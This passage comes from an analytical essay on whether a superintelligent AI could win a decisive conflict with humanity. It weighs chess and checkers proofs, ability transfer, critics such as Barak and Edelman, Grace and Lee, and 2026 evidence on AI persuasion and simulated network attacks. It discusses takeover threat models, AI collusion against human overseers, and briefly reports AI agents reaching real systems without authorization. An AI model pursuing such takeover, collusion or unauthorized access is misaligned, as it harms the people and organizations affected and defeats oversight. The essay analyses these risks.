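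Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose tests make a forecaster 95% sure that an AI is a superintelligence in the problem-solving sense, and that a superintelligence in the stronger sense would win 99% of the time. Multiplying these gives 94%, but this leaves out the chance that an AI that meets the first definition also meets the stronger one. Suppose that chance is 50%, and that an AI that meets only the first definition would win 20% of the time. If an AI that meets neither would never win, the overall chance of a win is about 57%. Testing the AI on more mathematics could raise the 95%, but would do little to settle the 50% or the 20%.

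TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala take a similar step in a short reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum. They quote Bostrom's definition, then infer from such a being's intelligence that humanity would probably be unable to control it. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition, because a being that can outthink any one person can't necessarily overpower everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably in their book, so a reader could easily miss the difference. They also argue in a separate chapter that humanity could not compete, so they don't rely on the definition alone. They think the weaker kind of AI would be enough to cause human extinction. The takeover story in the second part of the book starts with AIs only slightly smarter than people, and the If Anyone Builds It page calls superintelligence "plausibly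 overkill". This substantive claim about conflicts between people and AIs could be right, but no choice of definition makes it more likely.

### A warning with an "if" in it

A defender might reply that the book's title is a conditional warning about what will happen if anyone builds an AI this capable, and that people can act on it even if they cannot certify any particular system. Someone who picks wild mushrooms may be unable to tell a death cap from an edible species, but if they know that death caps kill, they have a good reason to leave every similar mushroom alone. Likewise, if nobody knows which AI would be the first that could defeat humanity, developers have a reason to stop well before they think they have reached it.

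This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the warning is useless until a system has proved itself dangerous. But the mushroom warning works because people have died from eating death caps, and because botanists can describe a death cap without mentioning that it is deadly. "Any mushroom deadly enough to kill you will kill you" is also true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to eat. To work the same way as the death cap warning, the AI warning needs a description of the dangerous systems that doesn't already include winning, and some evidence that such systems would win.

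The warning also doesn't show how likely the mushroom in the person's basket is to be a death cap, but they don't need to know that if they don't mind missing a meal. People disagree much more about what they would lose by not building advanced AI, so many will want to know the probability.

### Proofs that need no opponent

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A beginner can work out how to win by reasoning backwards from the end. A player who faces one, two or three counters takes them all and wins. A player who faces four must leave one, two or three, and so loses. A player who faces five, six or seven can leave four and win. By the same reasoning, every multiple of four loses for the player who faces it. The first player therefore wins by taking one counter, leaving 20, and then leaving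 a multiple of four after every turn. A beginner who moved first and did this would beat a superintelligence, even in their first game.

Chess programmers use the same method to build endgame tablebases, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. For a king and rook against a king, the program lists every legal position, once for each player to move. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player who is in checkmate, and every stalemate as a draw. It then repeats two steps:

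- If a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, mark the current position as won.
- If every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, mark the current position as lost.

When another pass adds no new marks, the remaining positions are all draws, because neither side can force a win from them. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first.

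By 2018, endgame tables covered every combination of up to seven pieces, including the kings, which amounts to more than 400 trillion positions. Some of the forced wins take over 500 moves. Stockfish can misjudge a fortress, but a complete table lists every fortress within its range as a draw.

The most impressive result of this kind is in checkers (draughts on an eight-by-eight board). In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Schaeffer was also among the computer scientists who had expected machines to take much longer than they did to beat the world chess champion.

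Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions, too many to list, so Schaeffer's team worked from both ends. They built tables for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached the tables. To prove that a player can avoid losing, they had to check every possible reply by the opponent but needed only one good move for the player each time, so they could skip most positions. The work still took from 1989 to 2007, with some interruptions.

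Their program, Chinook, had a less conclusive record. It lost a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992. In the 1994 rematch, the first six games were draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because he was ill. He died the next year, so Chinook never had the chance to beat him in a full match. The proof does not depend on any of those games, and a program that follows it cannot lose to any opponent.

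### What the guarantee requires

Backward calculation starts from the final positions, so everyone has to agree which positions are final and who has won them. The rules must also be fixed, because each step uses a complete list of the legal moves. To use the answer, a player also has to know what position they are in.

The decisive contest lacks all of these. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Stockfish will reach checkmate whatever a human opponent does, "short of turning Stockfish off". Turning the program off is not a chess move, so a tablebase can omit it. In a conflict with an AI, people would try it early, and the AI might well have prepared for it. Nobody could list all the other options, because either side might invent a weapon or win over an ally that no one had thought of.

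Each side would probably also be unsure what the other had, and perhaps even how many AIs were involved. The end would be hard to define too. Human extinction would clearly be final, but no human victory would be as final, since people who had defeated one AI could always build another.

Researchers could prove a theorem about a simplified model of the conflict, but the forecast would then depend on how well the model fits the real conflict. For example, the mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of calculation can break a one-time pad, a cipher with a random key that is as long as the message and never used again. American codebreakers still read some Soviet messages from that decade, because the Soviets had used some pages of their key twice, which violated the proof's assumption that keys are never reused.

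A proof can also show that the weaker side need not lose. A superintelligence could not beat a person at checkers if the person followed Schaeffer's solution, and it could not read a message protected by a properly used one-time pad. Humanity may not have any such provable defence, but a much smarter opponent does not automatically have a way to win.

A player might not find a winning strategy even if one had been proven to exist. In 1977 Ken Thompson had his chess machine, Belle, use a tablebase to defend with a rook against a queen. The position was a proven win for the queen, and grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win it within 50 moves. He failed, then studied the endgame and won a second attempt on the 50th move. A proof that an AI's position is winning would therefore guarantee victory only if the AI could also find and carry out the right moves.

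### Can anyone predict a contest full of new ideas?

In a 2011 talk, the physicist David Deutsch argued that nobody can predict events that will depend on ideas people haven't had yet. He distinguishes predictions, which follow from good explanations, from prophecies, which are claims to know what is not yet knowable. *The Unknowable Future*, from noah's notes, gives as its example of a prophecy the physicist Albert Michelson, who was confident in 1894 that new discoveries would almost certainly never overturn the main laws of physics. Quantum mechanics proved him wrong within years. The decisive contest seems to be the sort of event Deutsch has in mind, since each side would be trying to think of things the other hadn't.

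Nesov (2011) replied with the chess comparison in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a LessWrong forum post. Nesov wrote that you know a chess AI will win even though you can't predict its moves. A reader who had beaten chess programs objected that this was false as written, so Nesov changed it to a "good chess AI". Another reader suggested "any chess AI that has beaten a grandmaster". Both corrections supply the missing premise about the program's ability, and the second bases it on a past result.

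A commenter who defended Deutsch thought the Kasparov example was irrelevant. "I can understand something about how Kasparov plays, and how I play," the commenter wrote, and a forecast that Kasparov will win just applies that understanding. Someone on the other side replied that the example shows we can know general facts about a system without knowing what new ideas it will have. Just as we know that Kasparov will beat us, this person argued, we could know that an AI will destroy or save us without knowing how.

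The defender accepted that people can predict small amounts of new knowledge in very limited areas. For example, a novelist who hasn't worked out the whole plot can still expect to finish the book. An opponent then said they couldn't write as well as the fantasy writer Brandon Sanderson, but could predict that his next book would sell and that he would beat them in a novel-writing contest. In the same way, the opponent argued, a "sufficiently intelligent" AI would win somehow, perhaps through chemistry, codebreaking or manipulating people. The defender replied that writers are a well-known phenomenon, and that predictions become less useful as people know less about what is going on.

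The defender is probably right about why these forecasts work, but calling the reason "understanding" is slightly misleading. People can predict Sanderson's success without being able to explain how he invents a plot, because his earlier books did well. Like the forecast about Kasparov, this one rests mostly on a track record. The AI version has the word "sufficiently" instead of a record, which brings back the problem with definitions.

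Another commenter asked about an AI that had solved chess and so would beat the defender every time. The defender agreed that such a program was possible, but said it would only be doing mathematics on a huge amount of data. It would create no new knowledge as it played, so people could predict its success without contradicting Deutsch. Tablebases fit this description well, and they are predictable because the calculation has already covered every move the opponent might make.

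If Deutsch is right, nobody can predict that humanity would win either. He thinks forecasts based on present knowledge are too pessimistic because they leave out solutions nobody has found yet. Nesov asked how anyone could know which way a forecast is biased if the future is unknowable. Another commenter pointed out that people who think their estimates are too pessimistic should change them. In a conflict, the AI could also find new solutions, so a forecast that leaves out new solutions is not clearly too pessimistic about humanity's chances.

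The defender's one general theory about AI was that human minds are universal, meaning that they can have any idea that any mind can have, so an AI could be faster than people but would not think in a fundamentally better way. An opponent answered that speed matters a lot, and that an AI might also save copies of its state and replace parts of its own mind. A computer can factor a 15-digit number in seconds, which no amount of training would let a person do. The defender replied that a person could use a calculator.

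Even if the defender's theory is correct, it doesn't settle who would win. A chess program that searches one ply deeper than its copy uses the same methods, but in Thompson's experiments it won most of their games. Nobody has measured how much an advantage in thinking speed is worth in a conflict.

### When understanding is enough

People have occasionally trusted their understanding of a device that had no record. When the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in 1945, nobody had ever set off a bomb of that kind. It worked by firing one piece of uranium into another, and the physicists were confident enough in this simple design to skip a full test. They were less sure about the plutonium bomb, which depended on a precisely timed inward explosion, so they tested one in New Mexico first.

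The Manhattan Project's scientists were confident in the untested uranium bomb because they had measured how the material behaved and had fired the gun mechanism with uranium that could not explode. They also had a well-tested theory of what would happen when the parts came together. Researchers might be able to measure some of an AI's abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, but they have no comparable theory of how those abilities would combine in a decisive contest against humanity.

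Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim special insight into how intelligence works. On the If Anyone Builds It page, they write that their case doesn't need it, because "We can see the truck barreling toward us" without a complicated model of its internals. A pedestrian can predict the harm without knowing how the engine works, because everyone knows what a heavy object moving at speed does to a human body. To make the same kind of forecast about an AI, people would need to know what a large advantage in problem-solving does to an opponent with more people and resources.

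## Does ability on other tasks predict victory in a conflict?

AIs have taken thousands of tests in mathematics, programming and science, and a forecaster might use the results to predict how an AI would do in a conflict with humanity. This works only if ability transfers, meaning that ability measured on some tasks predicts success on a different one. Employers rely on transfer when they hire graduates based on exam results. They are often right to, but transfer requires the new task to draw on roughly the same abilities as the old ones.

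### Many small differences that point the same way

Yudkowsky defends the idea that ability transfers between tasks in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, his 2025 story about a small-town chess club. One character, Mr. Humman, insists that no single number can describe a chess player. He argues that one player is good at forks and another at skewers, two ways of attacking two pieces at once, and that everyone plays worse after a bad night's sleep.

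Tessa, who argues with Humman in the grocery store, accepts all of this. She asks him to imagine every chess position and how likely he and Mr. Neumann, the club's best player, would each be to make each legal move. In each position, an arrow points to the player who would probably make the better move, and its length shows how much better. Some arrows point to Humman, but perhaps 90% point to Neumann. A rating predicts results well because it sums up these arrows, with more weight on the positions that come up often.

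Chess skills tend to go together because someone with more talent and practice is likely to be better at both forks and skewers. Tessa thinks something similar is true outside chess, since people who play chess well usually do better than average on other mental tasks. She argues that the mathematician John von Neumann was a better thinker than Humman, and that a superintelligence could be further above von Neumann than he was above Humman.

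Humman replies that intelligence is not a single line, so nothing can be "truly" smarter than a human. Tessa asks whether he is also in no sense smarter than a squirrel. If having many separate abilities made all comparisons meaningless, that one would be meaningless too. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that a general scale of intelligence makes sense.

The squirrel comparison doesn't show how much a lead on that scale helps in a conflict. In the 1950s the British government paid people to kill grey squirrels, but the squirrels kept spreading. The difference in intelligence was not enough for people to win, though presumably they would have won if they had cared enough to spend far more.

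How well ability on other tasks predicts victory depends on how much each ability matters in the conflict. The Go program KataGo was stronger in almost every kind of position than the program that beat it, but that program steered the game into the rare positions where KataGo was weaker. A new task also changes how much each ability matters. If a conflict depended mostly on abilities that no test has measured, an AI could be ahead on nearly every test and a forecaster would still know little about who would win.

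### How strongly do abilities go together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across nearly all mental tests. AI systems show it too. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of language models on standard tests, or benchmarks. A single number for each model accounted for about 80% of the variation in their scores.

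Even if ability on tests carries over only weakly to conflicts, a large enough lead by an AI could support a very confident forecast. Suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with success in conflicts, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Someone two standard deviations above average on the tests (roughly the top 2%) would then have an expected ability in conflicts only 0.6 standard deviations above average, and about a 74% chance of being better at them than the average person. If the same relation held for an AI ten standard deviations above average on the tests, its expected lead in conflicts would be three standard deviations, and its chance of being better than the average person would be 99.9%.

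This helps explain why people who expect an AI to win aren't much troubled by clever people who lose arguments, elections and wars. But the calculation assumes that the relation continues as a straight line far beyond any human score, which is the same kind of extrapolation as the "1 in 24,000" for an amateur against Carlsen. It also assumes that a correlation found in people applies to AIs, which acquire their abilities in a very different way.

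### Language models at chess

Chess offers a simple check on the second assumption because people already know how to measure chess skill. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, one of OpenAI's older language models, played at a rating of about 1750. He found that GPT-4, a newer model that did better on most other tests, was much less reliable at chess. Anyone judging by general ability would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would play better.

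Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose language models in August 2025. The models could not use chess engines, and one lost its first match because it kept failing to find legal moves. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, 4–0. Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that o3's rating was about 1200 and Grok's about 800. A few months earlier, OpenAI had reported that o3 outperformed nearly all human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A person that good at programming would probably have become much better than 1200 at chess after seeing as many games as o3 had in its training.

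In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the platform's chess rankings and played much better than the previous Gemini models. This fits the idea that general progress also tends to raise chess ability. But the rankings come from games between language models, so they don't give a rating against people. Newer models may also play much better.

These results show that an AI can be excellent at one demanding task and mediocre at another that people would expect it to do well. They are weaker evidence that such gaps would protect its opponents in a conflict, because outside a tournament, a language model with access to a computer could download Stockfish. A gap matters more if no existing tool can fill it, which may be true of keeping a coalition together.

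### Do the returns to intelligence shrink?

An AI that was better than people at almost everything might still have a much smaller advantage in some kinds of task than in others. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, accept that AI could far surpass all humans in many fields, but doubt that this would give it a decisive advantage in long-term strategy.

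The main example is weather forecasting. Small measurement errors grow as the forecast extends further ahead. If the errors double every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for only two days longer. To gain ten days, the forecaster needs measurements 32 times as accurate. Eventually the best computer model does no better than a simple rule anyone can use, such as expecting the average temperature for the time of year. A better forecaster's large advantage over a few days therefore almost disappears over a few months.

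Barak and Edelman think that companies, wars and politics work in much the same way. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a game of chess. A company's ten-year strategy and a plan to take over the world are both long-term. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

Kaj Sotala had already replied to an earlier version of this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. His evidence comes from a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. The best participants, called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days before an event than the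 others were 100 days before. They probably didn't consider vastly more factors, so a modest improvement in method made forecasts useful about three times as far ahead.

Questions about the next 300 days are still short-term compared with a plan to take over the world. Sotala also cites Tetlock's earlier, less encouraging finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. These findings fit Barak and Edelman's picture fairly well, but they suggest that the point where skill stops helping can move.

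Sotala's other, more damaging reply cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who say that skill helps in poker and warfare even though both are highly uncertain. A good poker player can't predict the next card and can lose any particular hand, but makes decisions that win more money on average. Libratus beat four professionals this way.

Small advantages can add up to a large one. If two sides fight 101 independent engagements, the stronger side has a 55% chance of winning each, and whoever wins more of them wins the war, then the stronger side has about an 84% chance of winning the war. With 1,001 engagements, its chance is 99.9%. Chaos limits how far ahead both sides can see, so an AI would need only to make better decisions than its opponent repeatedly. However, Barak and Edelman's argument would be much stronger if the conflict depended on one or two events that nobody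 could foresee.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs to find only one clever long-term plan that works, so they would have to show that no such plan exists. But the AI would also have to know which plan would work before trying it, and Barak and Edelman think that kind of prediction is impossible.

### Humans with AI on their side

Barak and Edelman also think the chess comparison matches the AI against the wrong opponent. In a conflict, people would use every tool they had, including other AI systems. The relevant contest is therefore between an AI with long-term goals and people assisted by AIs that have only short-term ones. They suggest imagining two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AIs.

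The journalist Timothy B. Lee reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He points out that a person can get about an even chance against a chess engine by running a copy of it and playing the copy's moves. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and he expects rival companies to release similar systems within months. He therefore asks whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best.

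This is a good objection to any forecast that pits an AI against people with no AI of their own. But to get Lee's even chance in chess, a person has to play whatever the engine recommends, including moves they don't understand. Barak and Edelman say that in the 1990s and 2000s a person working with an engine could consistently beat an engine alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner stopped adding anything.

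In a real conflict, people would need to know that their own AI was advising them honestly and wasn't cooperating with the opposing AI. Lee thinks people will probably still be able to give copies of leading models different goals. Barak and Edelman expect that people could check an AI's reasoning even if they couldn't have produced it themselves. If they are all right, the opposing AI's lead over people advised by their own AI could be small. If people can't control the goals of any very capable AI, adding more such AIs may not help.

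### What the Swedish army's tests show

Barak and Edelman support their claim about long-term decisions with data on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests, mostly at 18, and later entered various occupations. The tests give a cognitive score from 1 to 9.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
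| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

People who make the longest-term decisions mostly score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and lawyers, even though chief executives of large firms earn about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

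The test could not have shown a group average more than two standard deviations above the mean, even if the true average were higher. Its top score, 9, covers roughly the highest 4% of men, and Barak and Edelman's conversion counts it as two standard deviations above the mean. A group of geniuses would therefore average 9 and appear in the table as 2.0. Doctors also average well below three standard deviations above the mean, and nobody concludes from this that intelligence matters little in medicine.

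An average of 0.85 standard deviations above the mean implies that a man two standard deviations above it is about 5.5 times as likely as an average man to run a large firm, if ability varies as much among these chief executives as among other men. The averages rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.85, and members of parliament score higher than mayors. We might expect the opposite if intelligence mattered less as decisions affected more people over longer periods.

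*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015), a separate analysis of the Swedish records, linked the test results of 1.3 million men to their later careers. It looked at even larger companies, those with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.2 billion). The median chief executive of such a company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. Judged on cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability, these chief executives were about level with or above doctors, lawyers and engineers. The gap between doctors and chief executives in Barak and Edelman's table therefore depends partly on which companies count as large.

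Other results in the same analysis support Barak and Edelman. The psychologist's rating predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive score did. The three traits together explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large companies receive. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 male managers had a better combination of traits than the median one but did not get such a post during the seven years of the data. Some of that is unavoidable, because there are far more managers than large companies.

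All these figures describe who gets a job, so they are only indirect evidence of how much intelligence helps someone do it. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, which favours people who do well on tests, while company boards look for other things as well. Barak and Edelman reply that boards pay chief executives so much that they would presumably hire smarter ones if that made the company more successful. That is reasonable, but a board can choose only among people. No candidate can think a thousand times faster than the others or copy themselves, so the Swedish data can't show how much those advantages would help.

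### From intelligence to power

Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, is sceptical that greater intelligence leads to power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she notes that elephants are smarter than gnats but haven't taken control of them, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She also cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is useful but doesn't give them control over everyone else.

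Most of these examples are not conflicts, since elephants have no reason to rule gnats and Mensa's members have never tried to seize power. Grace's more general argument is harder to answer. Suppose David begins with more money, allies and public trust, while Charlotte is more intelligent. People with more power may tend to gain still more of it, but that favours David. To predict that Charlotte will win, a forecaster has to believe that intelligence eventually outweighs all the other advantages, and Grace doesn't know of any reason to think so.

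One reply is that people are so similar in intelligence that comparing them reveals little about much larger differences. Grace disputes this using chess, where she estimates that the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart. Guesses on an online forum put the gap between an amateur and a program making random moves at anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. She argues that if people vary that much, large effects of intelligence should already be visible among them.

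The evidence for her numbers is poor, but she may be right about chess. By the usual figures, the gap between Carlsen and titotal, the amateur rated 1100, is larger than the gap between Stockfish and Carlsen. This counts against the view that human differences are negligible, but it also shows that an AI's lead can be decisive without being larger than the human range. And a wide range of chess ability doesn't mean that people differ as widely in everything that would matter in a war.

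Grace concedes that AIs probably have plenty of room to outperform humans in competitive tasks, because the value of getting better at these tasks depends on the opponent. A slightly better strategy can win a battle, whereas a slightly better fork is hardly worth inventing. She expects that AIs can likely beat humans in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss.

She still thinks the result depends on how much thinking the AIs can do in total. If together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world. If they were as capable as a million present-day civilizations, they probably could. Few people on either side would dispute those extremes, but the two sides disagree about the enormous range between them.

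Lee argues that chess players begin with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas an AI that turned against humanity would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have. He adds that the physicists who built the atomic bomb and the mathematicians who broke German codes in the Second World War were probably smarter than Roosevelt and Churchill. They still ended the war with little political power, because their ideas were useless without a government's money and factories.

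That history fits Lee's view, but scientists like Alan Turing and politicians like Churchill were on the same side, so the war didn't test what would have happened if they had fought each other. It did show that intelligence can be extremely valuable to a side that already has resources. An AI might obtain resources by working for people, persuading them or stealing.

The odds games in chess are a closer match for Lee's point about unequal resources, since skill often made up for the missing pieces. But people needed the results of those games to learn how much skill would make up for a missing knight, and nobody has comparable results showing how much intelligence would make up for starting without an army.

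### Can today's scales measure the gap?

Researchers now rate AI systems on two widely used scales, and both have risen quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. The formula for a model's predicted score on a benchmark is:

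score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. The formula is close to Elo's, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between values matter, so Epoch fixes the scale by assigning chosen values to two models.

The organization METR records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

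| Model | Date | Epoch's index | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the latest index value, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A later correction to *Time Horizon 1.1* lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%.

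METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chess club in Yudkowsky's story had the same limit, because no member was strong enough to show how good the visiting master was.

Epoch's index can keep rising as researchers add harder benchmarks, but its comparisons over several years are indirect. Few tests are informative about both GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, because the newest models get almost everything right on the old tests and GPT-4 would get almost nothing right on the hardest new ones. The two are compared through models released in between, much as Stockfish is compared through older engines with the programs that played Kasparov.

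Unlike the chess chain, neither AI scale can be traced back to a contest with people. Epoch's index is based on benchmarks, which have no opponent, so a high score can't be converted into a chance of beating a human. METR's measurements use people only to time the tasks, and those people don't try to stop the AI from finishing its work.

METR's results also have little bearing on Barak and Edelman's argument, even though task length sounds like the horizon they have in mind. A program that takes a person 16 hours to write is still a short-term goal in their sense, because someone can test it as soon as it is finished. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, seven doublings would raise it from 16 hours to roughly 2,000, a year of full-time work, in about 28 months. AI would then be far more capable, and most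 people would reasonably worry more about a conflict. But METR would still be measuring whether the AI could finish a well-defined project with nobody working against it. Neither scale includes results from contests with human opponents, such as attempts to persuade people or break into their computers.

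## What results do AI systems have against people outside board games?

Researchers have tested AIs on persuasion, hacking and other abilities in separate experiments, usually comparing them with skilled people. By December 2026, they had results from text conversations, simulated computer networks, forecasting tournaments, drone races, simulated air combat and Diplomacy, a negotiation game. These results are the closest thing anyone has to a track record for the decisive contest. AIs matched or beat the experts in most of the tests, but no test involved people who knew they faced an AI and could use any means to stop it.

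### Persuasion

Timothy B. Lee's point that a hostile AI would start with few resources matters less if the AI can talk people into handing over theirs. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person arguing for that position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the researchers measured a persuader's effect as the change in opinion beyond that group's.

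The researchers gave the human persuaders incentives to try hard. The strongest group consisted of 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions themselves and each did about eight hours of paid research. They competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
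|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people in the first two experiments, and none of them did better than the AIs' average.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their average effect rose by one point, a gain small enough to be due to chance. In Go, by contrast, Kellin Pelrine learned to beat a top program just by studying its losses.

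Slowing the AI down reduced its lead much more than coaching the debaters did. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Like an odds game in chess, this removes one advantage to show how much of the lead depended on it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

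The AI's lead therefore seems to come from supplying more material, true or not. This is not very reassuring about text, since nobody could make a hostile AI write slowly. But it leaves open how well an AI would do in a meeting or a phone call, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

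The effects mostly faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later.

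In these experiments, the AI and the debater never argued in front of the same listener, so neither could answer the other's claims. The listeners had no particular reason to resist, and nobody warned them that the persuader might be manipulating them. All the persuaders were strangers, and a friend or colleague might do better. The experiments are strong evidence that AIs can shift the opinions of unsuspecting strangers in text more than experts can, but much weaker evidence that an AI could persuade a suspicious official to do something dangerous.

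### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measures their hacking ability on simulated company networks called "cyber ranges". Its range The Last Ones requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

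Neither range had security staff or much defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and planned to build ranges with defenders.

A harder range followed on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a network with stronger security and no route that its designers had deliberately left open. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. By the method used earlier for perfect records, 12 successes out of 12 support a true success rate of at least 78% on that network.

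Zero Energy had software that automatically detected and blocked attacks, but still no people or AIs responding to them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of the network's protections was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended.

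Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the tests don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours, which would have given a security team some time to notice it. AISI's tests had no such team, so the results don't show whether one would have caught the model. If detection had carried a penalty, the model might have tried harder to stay hidden, which might have slowed it down.

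Direct comparisons with human hackers are older. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* describes a competition in which AI teams did about as well as 403 human teams on simple one-step problems but far worse on the final problems, which took several steps. The gap on longer problems has probably narrowed, because the event took place before the models of spring 2026 came out. The company that ran the event sells security training. Both sides worked on the same puzzles rather than attacking or defending against each other.

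AI agents also reached real organizations' systems without authorization in 2026, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people and organizations during one of AISI's own tests. These cases add evidence about real targets, but most of the targets had no warning, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would do against people who were expecting it.

### Forecasting

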